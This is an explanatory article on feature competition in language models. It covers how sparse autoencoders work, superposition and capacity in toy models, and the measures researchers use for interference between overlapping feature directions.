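# Feature competition in language models: whether sparse autoencoder features suppress or displace one another

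## What does it mean for features to compete inside a language model?

Feature competition is a loose name for several ways in which the concepts that a language model represents, or the units that researchers use to track those concepts, interfere with one another. It is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its outputs. Researchers in the field say that one feature suppresses or displaces another, but they do not always mean the same thing. Sometimes this happens in the language model itself, and sometimes only in the tool used to study it. In other cases, neither feature affects the other, and the two topics just rarely appear in the same sentence.

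### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, which changes from layer to layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard picture, in which each layer has an attention part that brings in information from other tokens and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. At any layer, the vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier parts have added, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

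Most work on features assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. The further a token's activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the bridge at that token.

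There are many more concepts to represent than a language model has dimensions. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this literature, has 512 dimensions, so it can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than this by using directions that are almost perpendicular and therefore overlap slightly. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, add that each feature must be absent from most tokens, since otherwise interference between the overlapping directions would cancel the benefit of the extra features.

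### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one would like to recover the stock and find out which few are in use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts both. It has a set of units called latents, usually many more than the vector has dimensions, and every latent has an encoder direction $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. Given an activation vector $x$, the encoder first computes a score for each latent, the pre-activation:

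$$p_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

A nonlinear rule then sets most of the scores to zero and leaves the activations $z_i$. The decoder adds up the directions of the latents that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small while limiting the number of active latents. The original design does this with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations to the loss. The average number of latents active on one token is called L0. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300, or under one in 100,000, were active on an average token. The reconstruction still explained at least 65% of the variance of the model's activations. Since up to 35% was left unexplained, something that appears absent in an SAE may still be present in the model.

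Four common rules turn scores into activations. Each sets the activation $z_i$ to the score $p_i$ if a condition holds, and to zero otherwise.

| Rule | $z_i = p_i$ when | What keeps latents few in training | Can another latent's score change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $p_i > 0$ | L1 penalty on the activations | No |
| JumpReLU | $p_i > \theta_i$, a positive threshold learned for each latent | L0 penalty on the number of active latents | No |
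| TopK | $p_i$ is among the $k$ largest scores on this token | The rule itself | Yes |
| BatchTopK | $p_i$ is among the $n \times k$ largest scores in a batch of $n$ tokens | The rule itself | In training, yes; afterwards, no |

When a feature is absent, its latent's score is often still slightly above zero, and ReLU lets it through. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that lowering the bias would remove these false positives but would also make every true activation too small. JumpReLU instead sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged.

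TopK fixes the number of active latents per token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, but acknowledged that using exactly $k$ latents for every token is probably not ideal. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead limited the total number of active latents across a batch, and some tokens then used a single latent while others used more than 80. After training, they replace the ranking with one fixed threshold so that a token's active latents don't depend on the rest of the batch. This threshold is the smallest positive activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. The SAE then behaves like a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share a threshold.

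The last column of the table matters most for competition. With ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent activates depends only on its own score. If two such latents appear to exclude each other, either the exclusion was already in the activation vector or training built it into the weights.

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single vector. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, and researchers can use its weights to trace how latents in one layer contribute to latents in a later one.

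Many papers also call latents "features", but the distinction matters because a latent is part of the SAE and may poorly track the corresponding feature in the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large tests in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better at detecting known concepts than classifiers built on the raw activations. They still defend SAEs as a way of discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. When a latent stops activating, neither the tests nor this defence justifies concluding that the model has stopped representing the concept.

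### Five things called competition

In the sentence "The crane stood motionless over the harbour", the word "crane" could mean a bird or a machine. Suppose the model has a feature for each meaning and an SAE has a latent for each. Someone who claims that the two compete could mean at least five different things.

They may share room in activation space. If the two directions overlap, whatever reads one of them also picks up some of the other. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) writes this out for the simplest case, in which $x$ is exactly a sum of unit-length feature directions with strengths $a_j$:

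$$d_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, a_j$$

Suppose the directions of the machine and bird features overlap by 0.2, and the text is about a building site, so the machine feature has strength 5 and the bird feature has strength 0. The bird reading is then 1, even though the feature is absent. If the overlap were −0.2, a bird feature of strength 1 would read as zero, and an observer could easily call that suppression. The telltale sign of overlap is that one feature's reading shifts in proportion to the overlap as the other feature's strength changes. High overlap alone does not show that two features interact. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that two latents that never fire together contribute no interaction to the reconstruction, however close their directions.

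In selection on a single input, latents compete for a limited number of places. On the harbour sentence, the bird and machine latents may both have clearly positive scores, but if the autoencoder keeps only the top $k = 32$ latents and the bird ranks 32nd and the machine 33rd, the machine latent is set to zero. One can show this by keeping the activation vector fixed and either deleting the bird latent or raising $k$ by one. The machine latent then becomes active, although nothing in the language model has changed. In a subtler version, called explaining away, one latent's activation falls because another already accounts for the evidence.

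Training adds a slower kind of displacement. Early on, a latent for birds in general might fire on the word "crane", and later a latent for cranes alone might fire on those tokens instead. It is also possible that a latent for the machine sense of "crane" never gets established. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes how that happens under TopK. A latent that never ranks among the top $k$ on any input receives no gradient on its encoder weights, so it cannot improve, though it may begin to rank once the activations of the latents above it shrink. Comparing the same tokens across training checkpoints would give evidence of displacement if one latent stops firing on them as another starts.

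The number of dead latents is not a reliable measure of competition, because a latent can also die without being outranked by another. Simon and colleagues describe latents whose scores are negative on every input from the start. About 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were dead, although that SAE had no step that ranked latents against one another.

Competition can also mean only that two features are negatively correlated. Over a large body of text, the bird latent tends to be off when the machine latent is on, because people who write about wetlands seldom mention tower cranes. The claim is just that the correlation between the two activations across inputs is below zero. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) calls strongly negative pairs "feature rivalry" and describes suppression between features, but the correlation alone is equally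 consistent with suppression and with writers' habits. A strongly negative value also requires latents that are on for a good share of the inputs in the sample. Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength and never together, have a correlation of only about −0.01.

The strongest claim is that one feature inhibits another in the model's own computation, so that the presence of the machine feature at one layer weakens the bird feature at a later one. Observing activations can't establish this. Researchers have to add the machine direction to the activations (steering) or remove it, then run the rest of the model and measure how the bird feature changes. Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that fires on apostrophes. This lowered the model's score for a following "s" more than the score of any other token, so the latent had been promoting the "s". If the machine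 feature inhibits the bird feature, removing it should make the bird feature stronger.

The experiment can overstate inhibition, though. The residual stream carries an added vector forward to later layers, so if the machine and bird directions have a negative dot product, adding the machine direction lowers the bird reading before any later layer has computed anything. Only the drop beyond that amount counts as inhibition. Transcoders offer another way to look for inhibition. Dunefsky and colleagues show that an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later latent's score is its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. Activations are never negative, so if the dot product is negative, the earlier latent can only lower the later one's score along that path.

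These can occur together, and one can look like another. The machine latent could be inactive on the harbour sentence because of negative overlap, because it ranked too low, or because of real inhibition two layers earlier. The SAE's output would look the same in all three cases.

### The other "feature suppression"

In papers from around 2024, "feature suppression" often means that an SAE's activations are too small across all features, which has nothing to do with competition between features. This effect is also called shrinkage, which is a better name because it is less confusing.

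The cause is the L1 penalty. Take a dictionary with a single latent and a feature of strength $g$. Training looks for the activation $a$ that minimises

$$(g-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

and the answer is $a = g - \lambda/2$, or zero if the feature is weaker than $\lambda/2$. With $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ the SAE reports one half, which is the example that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use to introduce the problem. Strong features lose the same fixed amount as weak ones, and the weakest disappear. There is only one latent in the example, so whatever this is, it isn't competition.

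The effect was large in early SAEs. L1-trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from the winter of 2023–24 gave reconstructions whose length averaged under 90% of the original at every layer except the last. Retraining the decoder side without the L1 penalty raised the average to between 92% and 98% at the other five layers.

Shrinkage explained only part of the missing length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that any imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input on average, even when it is unbiased, because its mean squared length equals that of the input minus the mean squared error. An SAE that fails to capture 19% of the squared length would produce reconstructions about 90% as long as their inputs even without shrinkage. To isolate shrinkage, they measure the scale of the reconstructions relative to the best-fitting scale. This ratio was below 1 for L1-trained SAEs, falling further as the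 penalty grew, and close to 1 for their own design.

That design, the Gated SAE, applies the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides which latents are active, and not to the part that estimates how strong they are. The other rules remove the cause more directly. JumpReLU SAEs use a penalty that is the same for every active latent, whatever its strength, and TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty at all. Gao and colleagues tested TopK by fixing the set of active latents on each token and then searching for the activations that best reconstructed the vector. On average, these activations were higher than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs.

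## Why would features compete for space in a model's activations?

If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Training could avoid this by leaving out the surplus features, so a theory has to explain why it doesn't and which features end up overlapping. This is hard to study in a language model because nobody has a full list of the features it should contain. Most of the theory therefore comes from networks small enough for researchers to choose the features themselves.

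### A network with more features than room

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the network that most later work starts from. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and each number is by definition the strength of one feature. A feature is off, with strength zero, with probability $S$ (its sparsity). Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list through a bottleneck of $m$ dimensions, fewer than $n$, and then recover it. Each feature has a direction $w_i$ in the bottleneck, so the activation vector there is

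$$x = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product with the same direction, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero:

$$\hat{a}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the average of $\sum_i I_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2$. The importance $I_i$ represents how much a real model's performance depends on the feature. Here $w_i$ is the feature's direction in the network, but the readout uses it as an SAE uses an encoder direction.

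Without the ReLU, a network with $m$ dimensions gains nothing by storing more than $m$ features, so it keeps the $m$ most important ones. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was always on, the network gave the top five a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, more of them got directions. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so at higher sparsity.

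In the smallest case, a network has two features and one dimension. It can drop one feature, or it can store both as an antipodal pair, in opposite directions $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The activation is then $x = a_1 - a_2$. If only one feature is on, its readout is correct, and the other readout is negative, so the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both are on. With $a_1 = 0.8$ and $a_2 = 0.3$, the first feature reads as 0.5 and the second as 0. The features appear to suppress each other only because their directions have the most negative overlap possible.

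In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the expected squared error from sharing with that from dropping a feature, for features that are either 0 or 1 and are on independently with probability $p$. Dropping one feature gives an expected error of $p$. The antipodal pair fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$, and it then gets both wrong, so its expected error is $2p^2$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing because it assumes that the network outputs zero for a dropped feature. Outputting the feature's average strength instead would reduce the error from dropping to $p(1-p)$ and move the break-even point to one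 third.

A feature's importance also affects whether it gets space. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often both features were active from always to 1% of the time. They trained ten networks at each setting. Depending on the setting, the networks represented only the first feature, both features in the same dimension, or only the second. The outcome changed abruptly from one arrangement to another. The exact losses of the three arrangements confirm this, because the best arrangement switches where two loss curves cross.

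### How much of a dimension does a feature have?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, express a feature's share of the space as its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Every overlap, positive or negative, lowers the capacity. A feature without a direction has a capacity of 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity "dimensionality".

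In the antipodal pair, each feature has a squared dot product of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so its capacity is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Now take three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Any two of them have a dot product of $-1/2$, so each has capacity

$$C_i = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Shi and colleagues show that if only one of the three features is on, the ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If two are on at equal strength, the readout gives half the true value for each. If all three are on equally, their directions cancel and $x$ is zero, just as it is when no feature is on, so no readout could tell those two inputs apart.

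Many small overlaps can lower a feature's capacity as much as one large overlap. A feature that overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others has a capacity of $1/(1 + 100 \times 0.01) = 1/2$, although none of them would disturb it much on its own.

The capacities add up to 1 in the pair and to 2 in the triangle, the number of dimensions in each case. They can never add up to more. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $w_i$, and let $F = WW^\top$. The denominator of $C_i$ is then $w_i^\top F w_i$. With $F^+$ for the pseudo-inverse of $F$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

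$$C_i \le w_i^\top F^{+} w_i \quad\text{and so}\quad \sum_i C_i \le \mathrm{tr}(F^{+}F) = \mathrm{rank}(W) \le m$$

The rank is the number of independent directions in use. Total capacity is therefore fixed, and once training has used all of it, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

Scherlis and colleagues study how training divides this budget. They assume that extra capacity for a feature never makes the loss worse and that every division of the budget can be achieved by some set of directions. At the optimum, all the features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity for any of them would lower the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a dimension to itself if its marginal benefit is still above that common level when it has the whole dimension. It gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero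 capacity. Features share dimensions only when returns diminish, so that each increase in a feature's capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before. With increasing returns, every feature gets either a whole dimension or no capacity.

They solve one case exactly. Its network computes something instead of just storing its input, since it has to approximate $\sum_i v_i a_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, using fewer squaring units than there are features. The optimal capacity is

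$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The constant $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $m$. The kurtosis $k$ is larger the more a feature's strength is concentrated in rare, large values. For a feature that is on with probability $p$, with strengths spread evenly around zero when it is on, $k = 1.8/p$. The formula applies when $k$ is above 3, which here means that features are on less than 60% of the time. If they are on more often than that, the $m$ most important features take a dimension each and nothing shares.

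Suppose there are six features in three dimensions, each active 5% of the time. If they are equally important, each has a capacity of 1/2. If one becomes more important than the rest, these formulas give it a full dimension once it is 2.3 times as important as each of the others, and by then the other five have fallen to 2/5 each. If its importance instead falls below about 9% of theirs, its capacity drops to zero and the other five rise to 3/5 each.

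The exact figures depend on the network. In Elhage and colleagues' model, which had six features and three dimensions, a feature sometimes shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This never happened in the squaring network. Capacities in the six-feature model stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of settings. In another experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, capacities clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. Most of these fractions correspond to regular shapes, such as the tetrahedron (3/4) and the pentagon (2/5). Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this regularity is specific to the toy model.

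### Which features end up opposite each other?

Two overlapping features disturb each other's reconstruction most when both are on, so it matters how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks on correlated sets of features, which were either all on or all off, and anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature could be on at a time.

Training tended to place anticorrelated features in overlapping directions, especially opposite ones. For example, if the bird and machine meanings of "crane" are never active together, opposite directions can store both in one dimension without error. The same arrangement would be about the worst possible for features that always occur together, because they would cancel on every input where they mattered. Training put correlated features at right angles if there was room. If there wasn't, it put them close together,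 so that they raised each other's readings. When space was tighter still, it merged them into a single direction for their sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the network lost the difference between them.

With six features in three correlated pairs, the arrangement changed gradually with sparsity. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features were active more often, the two directions in each pair moved closer together until they merged.

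How often a feature is active also affects the layout. Five features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. When one of them was active more often, the other four moved away from it, and when it was active less often, they moved closer. Once it was rare enough, it disappeared from the network and the remaining four formed two antipodal pairs.

If real language models follow the same pattern, concepts that rarely appear together in text will tend to have opposed directions, and therefore negative overlap, even if neither inhibits the other.

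### When overlap helps

So far, overlap has been a cost that sparsity makes bearable. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this is only part of the story, because the features of real text are correlated in much richer ways than pairs that switch on together. Before the bias and the ReLU, a feature's readout is again its own strength plus interference, except that directions can now have any length:

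$$w_i \cdot x = |w_i|^2 a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, a_j$$

Interference can contribute to a correct readout. Suppose two features always occur together at the same strength $a$, and the network stores both along one direction with length $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each readout then gets $a/2$ from its own feature and $a/2$ from the other, which add up to the correct value, $a$. If one feature occurred alone at strength $a$, both readouts would give $a/2$, which is too low for the feature that is present and a false positive for the other.

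This also works on a larger scale. If the strengths of all $n$ features vary in only $m$ independent ways, a network without a ReLU can arrange the features so that the interference on feature $i$ equals $(1 - |w_i|^2)\,a_i$, the part of $a_i$ missing from the feature's own term. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The first experiment used 12 features whose correlations ran in a circle, so that each feature was most correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as did a network without one. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the interference. At 12 dimensions, every feature had its own dimension. So the same kind of network can use the overlap between features or filter it out, depending partly on how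 many dimensions it has.

To use data closer to language, Prieto and colleagues turned Wikipedia text into lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the toy network on about 1.6 million of these lists. The words are the features, so all the features are known. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers attribute this to the smaller weights needed by the solution that exploits correlations. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly $n$, the number of features. When the network exploits correlations instead, the total is only $m$, the number of dimensions.

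In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle, and seasonal words lined up with the months they occur with. When "December" was present, it raised the reading for "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" cancelled. Other researchers have found circles of months and clusters of related features in real language models, which makes the explanation plausible there too, although storing lists of words is very different from predicting text.

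Capacity doesn't distinguish the two cases, because its formula includes only the features' directions and not how often they occur together. The features that always occur together have a capacity of 1/2 each, and so do the members of an antipodal pair, although overlap completes the reading in the first case and corrupts it in the second.

### Not every feature competes with every other

In the toy models, features can share a limited budget of dimensions without all competing with one another. Scherlis and colleagues prove that when the features' capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, the features fall into groups at right angles to one another, and features interfere only with others in their own group.

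Ivanov and colleagues illustrate such groups with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair along the remaining axis. Activating heads or tails doesn't change the readings for rock, paper and scissors. The matrix $F$ stretches the plane by a factor of 3/2 and the axis by a factor of 2, which are the numbers of features per dimension in the two groups. Reordering the features or rotating the space doesn't change these factors, so $F$ still shows the grouping. Directions that $F$ stretches by the same factor form an eigenspace, and Ivanov and colleagues prove that when capacity is fully used, each feature lies within a single eigenspace.

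To test whether training uses all the available capacity, they trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The features' capacities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions throughout, though at high sparsity the total fell slightly short and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. They have checked this only in toy models, and nobody has yet measured directly whether the features of trained language models fall into separate groups in the same way.

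Some architectures divide the activation space into separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared an ordinary toy network with six dimensions to one with three experts of two dimensions each, where only one expert was active at a time. Both had to store 20 features, each on 10% of the time. The ordinary network represented 10 of them, and the experts together represented 8. Features in different experts did not interfere with each other.

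In larger networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the ordinary network packed more features into each dimension than the mixture of experts did, and its reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower at any given sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. With experts, the boundaries between dropped, shared and dedicated features also became gradual instead of sharp. If two features are stored in different experts and only one expert runs, the network can't read both on the same input. One feature can therefore shut another out on that input, though through the routing and not through overlap. The separation is also limited in a language model, because the experts usually replace an MLP and all write to the same residual stream, where their outputs can overlap.

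### Can a new feature push out an old one?

The budget describes a finished network, but displacement happens over time. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacities of individual features during training in a network where every feature ended up in an antipodal pair. Some features swapped places, with their capacities jumping from one value to another, and the loss fell suddenly as they did. The data stayed the same throughout, so the swaps improved the arrangement of existing features and did not make room for new ones.

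In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) did introduce new features during training. They studied continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and often loses what it learned earlier. A fixed random network turned lists of feature strengths into signals, and a second network passed the signals through a narrow bottleneck and then sorted them into classes. Two of their set-ups had 50 features and 25 classes, one with a nine-dimensional bottleneck and the other with a five-dimensional one. Each task used features that no other task used. Training also mixed in some stored examples from earlier tasks, a standard way to reduce forgetting.

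At each stage they fed in the signal for one feature alone and measured the feature's strength as the length of the resulting vector. They measured overlap by adding up the squared projections of all the other features onto that vector's direction. Overlap generally grew as tasks accumulated, but dipped temporarily whenever a new task began. The dip is hard to interpret because the measure also falls if the other features' vectors become shorter.

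They then fitted an equation that relates the change in a feature's strength to its current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared. Weak, heavily overlapped features lost strength fastest. Strong features persisted even in crowded directions, and for some of them more overlap was associated with slightly better retention. So new features don't easily displace an established one just by sharing its space.

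This is the closest evidence in the toy models for displacement by new features, and it is fairly weak. The findings are mostly qualitative, and the fitted coefficients varied between runs, although the direction of the main effects was stable. The equation shows that weakness and overlap go together with loss, but it does not trace the loss of an old feature to the arrival of any particular new one. The study also did not establish how closely a loss of strength tracks a loss of accuracy on the old task, which it lists among its limitations.

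### What capacity leaves open

Capacity depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input and can't show that a feature is suppressed on the harbour sentence. A feature with a capacity of 1/2 because of an antipodal partner is read perfectly whenever that partner is off, but it can disappear entirely when the partner is on and stronger. Distinguishing these cases requires the activations on that input.

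The result also depends on how one reads the feature. Shi and colleagues show that for the antipodal pair of 0-or-1 features, no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains almost all of the variance once the features are rare enough. A linear classifier's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that another feature has taken its place.

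Capacity also doesn't show that the model uses a feature. In the toy networks, every feature with a positive importance affects the loss because the researchers built the task that way. In a language model, a feature could have a whole dimension to itself without any later layer using it. Shi and colleagues note more generally that capacity places no bound on task loss or causal use, so a causal claim still needs an intervention.

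Capacity still matters to behaviour on average. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with small input changes, no larger than a tenth of the typical input's length, chosen to do the most damage. As superposition set in, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, because overlap lets an attacker change one feature's reading through small changes to many others. The vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

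The formula is also hard to apply to a language model because it needs the direction of every feature. An SAE's decoder directions can stand in for these, but any feature the SAE has missed is left out of the denominator, which makes the estimated capacity of its neighbours too high. If the SAE splits one feature into several nearly parallel latents, the estimate is too low because the copies are counted as competing features. To measure how much two latents interfere with each other in practice, researchers also need the latents' activations. Effective interference, for example, multiplies the overlap of two decoder directions by the average product of the latents' activations.

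## How is interference between overlapping features measured?

The simplest measures of interference compare only the directions of two features, usually the decoder directions of two SAE latents. More complete measures also account for how often and how strongly the latents are active together.

### Cosine similarity and its summaries

The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by both lengths:

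$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{|d_i|\,|d_j|}$$

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Many SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

The Gram matrix lists the dot products of all pairs. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions, the Gram matrix is $D^\top D$. For the earlier example of rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, it is

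$$D^\top D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros separate the two groups. But Ivanov and colleagues point out that this is visible only because the features are listed in a convenient order, which nobody knows in advance for a trained network.

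The matrix also doesn't show why two features overlap. In Ivanov and colleagues' examples, features for marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because the two topics almost never appear in the same text, while features for the days of the week might share dimensions because the model needs to represent their order.

An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so researchers summarise the matrix in a single number. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions:

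$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

It is a worst-case figure. One pair of near-duplicate latents brings it close to 1 even if all the others are perpendicular.

The mean maximum overlap is less sensitive to a single pair with high overlap. It is the average of each direction's largest absolute overlap with any other direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use it in *SynthSAEBench* to describe artificial data in which they know every feature. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the value is about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would have similar overlap if it stored a billion features.

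Most pairs overlap much less than that. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between different directions is at least

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

With Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's numbers, this gives a typical overlap of at least 0.035, and random directions come close to that minimum. So a feature overlaps about four times as much with its nearest neighbour as with a typical feature.

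Another measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) applied it to SAEs trained on toy data and found that the average was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true number of active features. At other L0 values, latents mixed correlated features and therefore overlapped more. High overlap between latents can thus come from a badly chosen L0 rather than from the model.

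These averages can also be uninformative. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used SAE latents as categories of reasoning steps. The researchers hoped to choose the set with the lowest cosines, but the values were near 1 in every configuration, so they switched to a measure based on meaning.

All these summaries use absolute values. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, keeps the signs and adds up each feature's overlaps with all the others. He compared toy networks trained normally with networks trained on inputs altered to cause errors. The features that the second group kept had totals closer to −1 than those it dropped. Elimadi treats positive overlap as the harmful kind, but negative overlap also causes errors when both features are on, as the antipodal pair shows. A signed total also hides cancellation, since a feature with overlaps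 of 0.5 and −0.5 gets the same total as a feature with none.

### Does overlap depend on the choice of metric?

A dot product weights all axes of activation space equally. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that this choice often has no basis in the network itself. If the next layer multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix $M$, then for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $x$ with $Ax$ and $M$ with $MA^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $MA^{-1}Ax = Mx$. But the Gram matrix of the feature directions changes from $D^\top D$ to $D^\top A^\top A D$.

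For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6. Stretching the second axis by a factor of three changes the second direction to $(0.6, 2.4)$ and lowers the cosine to 0.24. The next layer can undo the stretch exactly, so the network still makes the same predictions.

Cain tried such changes on two small image classifiers. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between the activation vectors of different images changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. These were cosines between whole activation vectors, not feature directions, and Cain did not test a language model.

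Whether the objection applies to a language model depends on which vectors are compared. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that it applies inside attention, where the model takes dot products between query vectors and key vectors. One can stretch all the queries and compensate in the keys without changing any of these dot products, so the cosine between two keys is arbitrary. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to avoid measuring angles there.

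Cain's change doesn't carry over to the residual stream either. Most language models rescale the vector by its overall size before each layer uses it. Stretching one axis changes that size by a different factor for each token, and later weights can't undo this. But at the end, the model compares the final vector with one vector per token in its vocabulary. There, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, any invertible change to one set of vectors, with the matching change to the other, leaves the output probabilities the same.

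One response is to use the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues designed to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes it as a correction for correlations among the output vectors. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those vectors, the product of two directions $u$ and $v$ is $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ instead of $u^\top v$. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues argue that directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway and that the correction can itself make them so. Right angles after the correction are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to separate the concepts.

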